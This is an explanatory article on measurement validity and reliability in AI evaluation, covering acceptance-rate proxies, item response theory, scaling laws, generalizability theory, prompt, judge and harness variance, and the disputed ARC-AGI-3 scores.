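# Why evaluation metrics for AI can become unreliable across tasks and populations

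## What an evaluation metric stands for

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns an AI system's outputs on a set of data into a number. Developers use these numbers to choose between versions of a model, researchers use them to report progress, and lawmakers now rely on them too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and that the Act lists benchmarks among the ways to determine this. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks together with a metric for scoring them.

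An evaluation score nearly always stands for something else. The GSM8K benchmark consists of grade-school maths word problems, and a model earns a point when its short answer exactly matches the correct one. Very few people care about those particular problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes what GSM8K is for as "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Social scientists call this a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly and that must be inferred from the behaviour it is supposed to produce. Getting from the construct to the score takes several steps, and each rests on an assumption that could be false.

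### From usefulness to an acceptance rate

Text-prediction tools make these assumptions easy to see. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer either accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. A common metric for such tools is the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions shown that are accepted. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics* lists it among the figures on the product's dashboard. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, which introduced a new model, reported a 12% higher acceptance rate and took this to mean that "you find suggestions more useful more often". That claim rests on a score, which was computed from a sample of data using a metric that stands for a construct, usefulness.

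A metric meant to measure usefulness assumes that the word has a single meaning. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, note that the quality of predictive typing may differ greatly between informal messages and scientific writing. Even for code, what counts as useful is not obvious. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, a study of the tool's early users, concluded that a flawed suggestion the programmer can tinker with may be more useful than a correct but obvious line. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend settling what a concept means before designing a way to measure it. They separate the broad concept from the evaluator's explicit definition, so that people outside machine learning can dispute the definition without having to infer it from the scoring rules.

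Acceptance rate then stands in for usefulness. This assumes that programmers accept suggestions when the suggestions help them, and that every acceptance is worth the same. The Copilot study tested this assumption by matching about 2,000 survey responses to usage logs. Respondents rated twelve statements about their productivity with the tool, and the researchers correlated the average rating with a range of usage measurements. Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation, at 0.24. To the researchers' surprise, it correlated more strongly than measures of how much accepted code was still in place some minutes later. But it accounted for only about 6% of the variation in reported productivity, so even the best proxy was weak. The survey is also a proxy, since it recorded how productive people felt. GitHub later decided that focusing heavily on acceptance rate could favour large numbers of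 short, simple suggestions, and it began to optimise also for the number of characters that users accept and keep.

The Copilot researchers emailed 17,420 users of an unpaid preview who had agreed to receive messages, and about one in eight gave an answer that the researchers could match to usage data. Applying the result to programmers in general assumes that acceptance means the same thing outside this sample. Its meaning seems to have varied somewhat even within the sample, where the correlation between acceptance and reported productivity was 0.135 among respondents with no years of experience and 0.265 among those with six to ten.

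*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts, some of them with suggestions from a language model. Indian participants accepted 25% of suggestions in an average task and Americans 19%, but the time saved was similar, at 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Indians also altered accepted suggestions in more of their tasks, and the researchers calculated that they had a lower writing speed per accepted suggestion. That last figure deserves some caution because it is a person's overall speed divided by the number of acceptances, so it tends to fall for anyone who accepts more, although the researchers tried to limit the problem by excluding essays with more than seven acceptances. If a tool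 is equally useful to two groups, a good metric should give it equal scores in both. Psychometricians call this property measurement invariance, and acceptance rate seems to lack it here.

Even for a fixed group of people, there is more than one way to compute a score. Participants in the writing experiment accepted 1,476 of 12,015 suggestions, or 12.3%, which is about half of the per-task average for Indians and well below that for Americans. The 12.3% figure gives every suggestion equal weight, while the per-task averages give every task equal weight. It is lower because people accepted a smaller share of suggestions in tasks where they saw more of them. Scores also depend on when people use a tool. Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends, with no change to the model. A careless comparison between a Tuesday and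 a Saturday would therefore show a relative improvement of about 11%. GitHub guards against this with A/B tests, in which different users work with the old and new versions over the same period.

The last link is the claim. Someone who concludes from a higher acceptance rate that the tool became more useful is assuming that all the earlier links held, and held equally well for both versions. A model could raise its acceptance rate without helping anyone, merely by offering shorter and more obvious completions. GitHub's new model probably did more than that, since it also produced a 20% increase in accepted and retained characters, but the acceptance rate alone could not have shown this.

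### True quality and measured quality

Google researchers Diaz and Madaio write μ∗(population, model) for the true quality of a model's output when a particular population uses it for a particular task. This quantity is latent, meaning that it is unobserved or too expensive to observe. They write μ(sample, model) for the value of a metric that an evaluator computes on data from a sample of that population. For Copilot, μ∗ is usefulness to programmers, and μ is the acceptance rate among the programmers in the logs.

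The notation includes a population because a metric approximates both a quality and, through the data behind it, a group of people. That group could be as small as the staff of one academic department or as large as everyone with access to a computer, and μ∗ may differ between the two even for the same model. Wallach and colleagues explain that social scientists have often been able to leave the population out of their accounts of measurement because they usually start with an already specified dataset. Evaluators of AI systems are less likely to have one, so they must specify the population and how they will sample from it.

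A little algebra shows why it helps to keep the two approximations apart:

μ(sample, model) − μ∗(population, model) = [μ(sample, model) − μ(population, model)] + [μ(population, model) − μ∗(population, model)]

The left-hand bracket is the error that comes from testing some people and not all. It shrinks as the sample grows, provided that evaluators draw the sample from the right population. The right-hand bracket is the error that comes from measuring something other than the intended quality. Logs from a billion users would leave it exactly as large as before. (The subtraction presumes that usefulness and acceptance share a scale, which is one more assumption.)

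For many purposes, the metric does not have to equal the construct. To choose the better of two models, an evaluator only needs μ to rank them in the same order as μ∗ would. If the acceptance rate were five points too high for every model, the choice would not change, but if it were too high only for models with short suggestions, the choice could be reversed.

### Reliability and construct validity

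Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone evaluated language models. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a publisher should establish about a test before releasing it, and found the existing notions of validity inadequate. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out the remedy in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which is still the standard reference. The paper defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

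Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety does require interpretation, because it might measure academic ambition instead. No single further number can settle this, but a pattern of results can help. The scores also agree with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is and are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition explanation. Cronbach and Meehl also denied that the measure used to check a test must be better than the test itself. People first took the mercury thermometer seriously because it agreed roughly with how hot things felt, and later came to trust it more than their own sense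 of heat. By the same reasoning, the survey in the Copilot study is not automatically more trustworthy than the usage logs.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a test score and the actions based on it, not to the test itself. Whether an interpretation holds for other groups and settings is an empirical question that stays open. Messick also named the two main ways an interpretation can fail. The test may leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, or its scores may depend on something irrelevant, as when long passages in a science exam lower the marks of poor readers. Irrelevant features can also make a test too easy. In HellaSwag, an AI benchmark for common sense, a model must pick the right continuation of a short text. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) points out that if a model can find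 the answer from the options alone, a high score is no longer good evidence of common sense.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019; conference version 2021) developed these ideas into a toolkit for computing. Reliability is roughly what statisticians call precision, the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when it is repeated under conditions that should not matter. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. The paper's simplest example is a person's height, where each reading equals the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings will be close to the true height. On dating websites, however, both men and women overstate their height, men more so, and averaging a thousand profiles gives a more precise estimate that is still too high. *Neither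 Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models to judge other models' output, likewise treats random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity.

Jacobs and Wallach give an example of poor reliability from American schools, where statistical models infer a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. One such model gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability hardly changes that fast, so something else must have affected the score.

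A measurement can also be consistent but measure the wrong thing. American health-care systems use models to identify the patients who would benefit most from extra support, and many of these models use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need for care. Cost is highly repeatable, since anyone who adds up the same bills will get the same total. But patients with poor access to care run up smaller bills than equally ill patients with good access. In an analysis that Jacobs and Wallach recount, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients made up only 18% of those whom one model selected, and that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Discovering this required a comparison with health records that the model did not use, because repeating the calculation would not have revealed it.

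Benchmark makers often skip such checks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and even an author's suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions could count as evidence. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Most articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

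### Ability, difficulty and rank

A plain percentage of correct answers mixes up how able the test-taker is with how hard the questions are. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the two together from a table of right and wrong answers. Its simplest version has one parameter for each item:

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

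The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. A model with an ability of 1 has a chance of σ(1), or about 73%, of correctly answering an item with a difficulty of 0. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the scale has no natural zero. Fuller versions of the formula add a second parameter for how sharply an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

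The one-parameter model lets evaluators compare AI models that answered different items and find items with unusual response patterns. It makes the strong assumption that a single ability lies behind all the answers, and that a more able AI model has a better chance on every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) cautions that evaluators must check this assumption before they trust the estimates. The check requires the answers to individual items, which evaluators routinely discard once they have the total. To show that this data can be kept, the paper compiles 10.7 million responses from 444 AI models to about 160,000 items.

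Researchers often only need to know whether two tests put models in the same order. A rank correlation measures this on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical), ignoring the size of the gaps between scores. If one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, Spearman's rank correlation, the most common version, is 0.8.

### Scaling laws

Much of the confidence that AI systems improve as they grow comes from scaling laws. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of models of different sizes, and its simplest form is a power law:

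E(F) = αF^(−β)

Here F is a resource such as training data, computation or the number of model parameters, and α and β are positive constants estimated from experiments. E is the error, which for language models is usually the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Suppose α is 10 and β is 0.1. With one unit of the resource the error is 10; with ten units it is 7.9, with a hundred 6.3, and with a thousand 5.0. Each tenfold increase in the resource reduces the error by less than the one before (2.1, then 1.6, then 1.3), and halving the error takes about a thousandfold increase. With an exponent like this the returns diminish, although Diaz and Madaio describe performance as improving "superlinearly" with data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reports that exponents are small in many experiments with language models. Researchers often add a constant to the formula to represent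 error that no amount of scale removes. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) counts this version among the most widely used.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text like its training data, but users rarely want text prediction for its own sake. People usually want to know how well a model performs downstream tasks, such as answering questions or writing programs. Scores on these tasks run from 0 to 1, so they cannot follow a simple power law forever. Kearns describes a common solution, which passes the logarithm of training computation through the same σ as in item response theory, with computation in place of ability. These fits are more fragile than fits for loss. According to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), each model family and each benchmark has its own constants, which researchers often have to estimate from only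 three to five models.

In Diaz and Madaio's notation, the vertical axis of any such curve shows μ for one metric and one sample. People conclude from the curve that models get better with scale, but that conclusion is about μ∗.

Diaz and Madaio call the relationship between a metric and its construct "precarious". A metric can track its construct closely for one task, one group of people and one generation of models, then stop tracking it when any of these changes. Because the evaluator still computes μ in the same way, the score may not reveal the change. They trace this instability to disagreement between metrics, the passage of time, differences between subtasks, and how people respond once a metric has consequences for them. Their objection to scaling laws builds on this instability. They argue that a single metric is likely to fit fewer of the people concerned as the population grows.

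## How much of a score comes from the test itself

Suppose an evaluator makes a second version of a benchmark, with new questions of the same kind, slightly different instructions and another grader. The same AI models should score about the same on both versions. If they don't, the original scores reflected the particular test as well as the models. Consistency between versions is a matter of reliability rather than validity, but a test whose scores change a lot between equivalent versions cannot measure any construct well.

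Versions of a test can differ in the items, the wording of the prompt (the instructions given to the model), the randomness in the model's answers, the person or AI model that grades them, and the software the model works through. Psychologists developed a way to work out how much each of these affects the score.

### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach, a co-author of the 1955 paper on construct validity, set out generalizability theory with three colleagues in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). The theory splits the error in a test score by source, whereas the simplest account treats a score as a true value plus a single error term. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the theory is used to estimate how far a score from one set of conditions would carry over to other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable.

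Take a design in which every model answers every item under every prompt. The mark for a single answer is then a sum of parts:

mark = average + model + item + prompt + model-item + model-prompt + item-prompt + residual

The model part is how much better or worse this model is than the others in general, which is what the evaluator wants to know. The item part is how easy the question is for all models, and the prompt part is how much the wording helps all of them. The model-item part is a model's particular strength or weakness on one question, and the model-prompt part is how much one wording helps or hurts that model in particular. The residual is everything else, including chance variation between runs. The variance of each part, written V, measures how widely that part is spread.

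Since all the models face the same items and prompts, an easy question or a helpful wording lifts every score equally and does not affect the comparison between them. Only the parts that differ from model to model can distort it. Averaging over many items divides the model-item variance by the number of items, and averaging over prompts does the same for the model-prompt variance. The coefficient is therefore:

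G = V_model / (V_model + V_model-item/n_items + V_model-prompt/n_prompts + V_residual/(n_items × n_prompts))

G runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in models' scores that comes from general differences between the models. It is also roughly the correlation between models' scores on two versions of the test, each with its own items and prompts. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that language models recommend, uses a coefficient of the same form to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions or more models.

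As an invented example, suppose that answers are marked out of 100 and that the four variances, in the order of the formula, are 4, 100, 3 and 200. With 100 items and one prompt, the denominator is 4 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 10, so G is 0.40. The evaluator can collect ten times as many answers and has to choose how to use them.

| Items | Prompts | Answers per model | Model-item error | Model-prompt error | Residual error | G |
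|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Spending the whole budget on new items raises G to 0.55, while spending it on putting the old items to the models in ten different wordings raises G to 0.73. With a single prompt, even infinitely many items would leave the model-prompt variance of 3, and G could not exceed 4/7, or 0.57. If the parts of the score follow normal distributions, a test with a G of 0.40 puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 72% of the time, and a test with a G of 0.73 does so about 83% of the time.

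The prompt can limit the test even though it looks unimportant in the raw data. In the example, the model-prompt variance is only about 1% of the sum of the four variances, but using many items averages out the large variances and not this one.

The coefficient covers only comparisons between models. Someone who wants to know whether a model answers 90% of medical questions safely must also consider the variance from items and prompts, since easy questions or a helpful wording would inflate the figure. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* therefore separates relative error, which changes the ranking of whatever is being tested, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect everything tested. Estimating any of these variances requires the score for each answer under each condition, which is another reason for evaluators to publish more than totals, as *AI Evaluation Should Require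 Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* demands.

### Prompts and repeated runs

Some measurements suggest that the wording of a prompt strongly affects how models rank. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, describes a study by Mizrahi and colleagues that ranked models on 25 tasks, using many paraphrased prompts. For 10 of the tasks, agreement between the rankings was below 0.55, on a scale where 1 means that every wording gives the same order. In 15 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases produced a negative rank correlation, so models that did well under one wording tended to do badly under the other.

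Messing (2026) collects similar results in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could spread a model's accuracy over 76 percentage points, though this was the widest spread found and is a poor guide to the difference between two sensible prompts. Romanou and colleagues (2026) attributed nearly half of the variance in performance to changes in the input that preserve its meaning.

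In Messing's own experiment, by contrast, prompts had little effect. It applied generalizability theory to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, using 200 items, three models, four prompts and eight repetitions. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance of the estimated score, and all effects involving prompts accounted for 2.7%. The 2.7% applies to a score averaged over four prompts. By the formula above, it would be around 10% for a single prompt, which is still modest. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) likewise argues, from a comparison of three families of prompts, that prompts contribute little variance compared with other sources.

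A fifth prompt in Messing's experiment helps explain why results can differ so much. It lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers ran on until the system cut them off. Messing excluded it because it did not require the same form of answer as the others. If it had been included and the cut-off answers counted as wrong, the share due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. A benchmark's sensitivity to its prompt therefore depends heavily on which prompts an evaluator accepts as versions of the same question, and the evaluator cannot settle that with statistics. An evaluator studying how a model copes with ordinary users, who rarely specify a format, might well accept the fifth prompt.

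Scores can also vary when the same model repeats the same test. A language model usually writes by drawing each word or word fragment at random from a list of likely ones. A random seed fixes the draws, and a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely option. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most likely option, but Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that differences in computing infrastructure still made accuracy vary, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

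On a benchmark with many items, however, most of this noise averages out. In the MMLU experiment, asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same number of calls on new items first and then on new prompts. The repetitions added little information. They can also give false confidence in a score, because a model that answers one prompt consistently may change its answers when the wording changes. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* notes that agreement between an AI rater's repeated runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model used.

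### Graders

Marking multiple-choice answers takes no judgement, but marking essays, conversations and computer tasks often does. Evaluators then rely on people, a fixed rule in software, or another language model, called an LLM judge.

Percentage agreement is a poor way to describe how well two graders match. Suppose that each passes 90% of answers, picking them at random. They will agree on 82% of answers by luck (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

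κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 85% of answers but would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger groups of graders and to scales with more than two grades. Both statistics equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports a study by Gurram that compared automated graders with human graders on tasks in which models use software tools. Two human graders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. A single LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.567 against the human verdicts. A panel of three LLMs reached only 0.432, so adding these judges did not improve agreement. A rule that checked the answer for a given string scored 0.049, close to chance.

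Human raters do not always agree either. Caban also cites an experiment in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, and their agreement was worse than chance (alpha = −0.203). Caban infers that nobody had defined the construct well enough to measure it. That is plausible, although graders from different communities may also hold different standards that no rubric would reconcile.

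Messing measured how much the choice of judge affects results on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. He had three LLM judges mark 141 responses from four AI models as safe or unsafe, under five wordings of the grading instructions and with eight repetitions. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording. The wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Most responses were plainly safe, so the disagreement was concentrated in the 6% that were borderline.

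Using three judges and three prompts in place of one of each would cut the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design with all its repetitions costs 120 times as much as the simple one and improves on this by only another 5%. (Messing works under contract for MLCommons, the non-profit organisation that publishes AILuminate.)

A fixed rule avoids disagreement, but like using patients' costs as a proxy for their need for care, it can be perfectly reliable and still wrong. Caban's example is a rule that marks an answer about the capital of France correct if it contains the word "Paris", which means it will always pass an answer that says the capital is Madrid and not Paris.

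### What a confidence interval covers

Evaluators usually express the uncertainty in a score as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of cases. For a percentage of correct answers, the simplest version starts from the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so its interval runs from about 72% to 88%. With the same score on 1,000 questions, the interval would shrink to about 77.5% to 82.5%.

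This calculation accounts only for the luck of which items went into the test. *GYROval* acknowledges this limit in its own intervals, which come from resampling its 225 scenarios 2,000 times, and states that it did not test variation in prompts. Many published intervals account for even less. Messing lists several benchmarks that hold the items fixed and count only the variation between repeated runs. OpenAI takes a similar approach in the reports it publishes with new models, and acknowledges that the intervals may be too narrow as a result.

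An interval that omits a source of error becomes more misleading as the data grows. Messing showed this using 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Three LLM judges scored all the pairs under five different prompts, and the simulation treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. Intervals from a single judge with a single prompt did reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's scores. This true value is only a consensus of LLMs, but averaging over judges and prompts also brought the verdicts closer to the human votes. Agreement rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges gave marks from 1 to 5, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the two answers directly.

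The software around a model adds uncertainty in the same way. An agent, a model that takes many actions to complete a task, works through a harness, which is a program that gives it instructions and tools, passes on the results of its actions and asks for the next one. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 tasks in a computer's command line. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at these tasks by 17 models under six harnesses and found that a harness helped some models more than others. This interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, which alone gives the gap between two models tested under one harness a standard deviation of about 5 points, however many tasks they attempt. The leaderboard's own intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing accounted for the choice of both tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16. The order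 of close neighbours on this leaderboard therefore deserves little weight, although overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good.

### Do errors multiply?

Evaluations of agents often involve more machinery than a set of questions and an answer key. A language model may write the tasks, another may play the part of a customer, and a third may grade the outcome. Caban argues that the errors of these stages compound. (The stages belong to the evaluation. They are not the steps that an agent takes within a task.) The argument gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes:

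V_total ≤ V_tasks × V_simulation × V_grading

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% of it survives (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). In this formula, V stands for validity, not variance.

Caban's new data covers only the grading. In a survey of 55 papers on agent evaluation, 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic. Three LLMs checked this classification by coding the same papers, and the four coders agreed at an alpha of 0.834. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Excluding the five papers that graded nothing themselves, and so had no agreement to report, leaves 21 of 50. Several of the others grade with a fixed rule, so they have no second grader to compare. Caban also judges that 80% of the papers used unsuitable or incomplete statistics, or none. The coders' agreement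 on that judgement was only 0.549, below the 0.67 minimum the paper sets for exploratory work.

For the other two stages, Caban relies on earlier studies. Zhu and colleagues found flawed tasks in 7 of 10 agent benchmarks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in one flawed airline-booking set. Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real ones on retail tasks and found that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. This variation is direct evidence of unreliability because the agent and the task stayed the same.

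Caban presents the multiplication as a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem, and does not compute a total for any real benchmark because no suitable figure for grading exists. Multiplying would be correct if each stage passed on the signal from the previous one with some independent noise added, because the correlation between the first signal and the last would then be the product of the correlations at each stage. But Caban's three quantities are a distance between two sets of tasks, a measure of agreement between simulated and real outcomes, and a measure of agreement between graders. Nothing guarantees that their product is an upper limit on anything. Errors can also partly cancel, as when tasks are too easy and the grader is too strict. The studies show that each stage can distort a score considerably, but not that the distortions multiply.

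### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out both the rules and the goal. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results, which show that this run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and that the same model scored 70.3% with the standard set-up. The change of set-up therefore accounted for almost 30 points.

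ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's results with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted one preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapted one, at about $19,000.

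OpenAI believes that the adapted harness reveals an ability that the standard one hides. It had already argued this in July about an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). As The Decoder explains, the official harness discarded that model's reasoning after every action, and the model scored 7.8%. Few people would play an unfamiliar game well if they forgot their reasoning after each move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on the games GPT-6 Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with the adapted one. This fits OpenAI's account, because it suggests that with the standard harness the model had been redoing work it could not remember.

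ARC Prize defends the standard set-up by arguing that comparisons are fair only without provider-specific settings. The adapted set-up may also change what is being tested. A benchmark of learning should arguably include deciding what to write down and using those notes to understand a new world. If software does some of that work, the 100% measures the model and the software together. TNW points out that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapted set-up when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard one.

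We can't choose between these readings by looking at the scores, because the readings disagree about what the test should measure. The higher score is the better guide for a customer who will use the model with its memory switched on. The standard harness is more suitable for comparing how well different companies' models learn from notes they write themselves, although it may still suit one company's models better than another's, as the interaction in Terminal-Bench shows. In the terms of generalizability theory, the two harnesses are not interchangeable samples from a larger set, so an average of 100% and 70.3% would describe neither use.

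Evaluators have to use the same harness for both models in a comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model, gave its score as 99.9%, and many reports, including one by TNW, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That implies a gain of 92 points, but the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, which produced the older model's score, the gain was 55 points, which is still very large.

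The harness also determines how much further progress the benchmark can measure. With the standard harness, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%, and switching to GPT-6.2 Astra added another 7.6 points. With the adapted harness, the extra effort made almost no difference (98.4% and 98.6%), and the newer model could improve on 99.9% by no more than a tenth of a point.

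## When tests of the same quality disagree

The many benchmarks for mathematics may not all rank the same two models in the same order. One possible reason is that a benchmark measures mathematical ability with error. Another is that the people who built the benchmarks meant different things by mathematical ability. Better measurement helps only with the first problem, so evaluators need a way to tell the two apart.

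### Error and definition

Error alone can make two benchmarks disagree surprisingly often. Suppose each correlates at 0.8 with the quality they both measure, and their errors are unrelated. The correlation between the benchmarks is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If all the scores are normally distributed, the benchmarks will put about 28% of pairs of models in opposite orders. Even if each benchmark correlated at 0.95 with the quality, which would be excellent, they would still order about 14% of pairs differently.

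Differences in definition are harder to see because the benchmarks often share a label. Wallach and colleagues point out that the makers of the MATH benchmark wanted to test problem-solving, while those of FrontierMath were thinking of what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, add that a software engineer may want to know how accurate a model's mathematics will be in an application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. A model that reaches correct answers by steps no person would take could do well on the engineer's test and badly on the cognitive scientist's without either test being wrong.

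Wallach and colleagues take their distinction between a broad concept and an explicit definition from the political scientists Adcock and Collier, who divide measurement into steps. Evaluators narrow the broad concept (the background concept) to a definition (the systematized concept) that states which observable signs count and how to combine them. They then build instruments, such as instructions for annotators, and apply them to data to obtain measurements. To measure how much a model's output demeans social groups, for example, they might choose the groups, define demeaning text by a list of linguistic patterns (such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease), and have annotators count how often each pattern appears.

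These steps help locate a fault. If a colleague objects that the list of patterns omits common slurs, the definition needs work. If a bug leaves one pattern out of the total, the instrument needs fixing. When two instruments use the same definition but give different results for the same outputs, at least one instrument is wrong. When the definitions differ too, we can't tell from the results alone whether the definitions, the instruments or both are responsible.

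Many benchmarks don't define what they measure precisely enough for this kind of diagnosis. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, describe stereotypes only broadly. Both relied on crowdworkers, who may have disagreed about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

The review by Bean and colleagues suggests that this is common. The experts found a definition of the construct in 78.2% of the articles and judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness". That leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Few of the articles used statistical tests, so readers often can't rule out error as the cause of a disagreement. These percentages are approximate, because when pairs of reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524.

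### Agreement across methods

Agreement between two tests is weak evidence if they could share a flaw. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore proposed judging a test by its disagreements with other tests as well. They call every test a "trait-method unit" because its scores depend on both the trait it is meant to measure and the method it uses. Validity requires agreement between very different methods, since agreement between very similar ones shows only reliability.

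The procedure is to measure each of several traits by several methods and correlate all the measures with one another. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity. These correlations should also be higher than those between different traits, whether the traits are measured by different methods or by the same one. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be the same whichever method is used. All the requirements after the first concern discriminant validity, the ability of a test to distinguish its trait from others.

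In Campbell and Fiske's invented example, two methods of measuring trait A correlate at 0.57. Traits A and B correlate at 0.51 when the same method measures both, but at only 0.22 when the methods differ. The gap indicates how much the shared method adds to the correlation. Without the second method, a researcher might have concluded that the two traits were closely related.

Real tests often did much worse than this. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates had probably recorded a general impression of each child, and the word-association test did not measure whatever they had noticed.

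A test can also fail because it agrees too well with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. But the humour subtest correlated at 0.48 with a comprehension test, and the mental-states subtest at 0.47 with a vocabulary test. The results did not support social intelligence as a separate ability.

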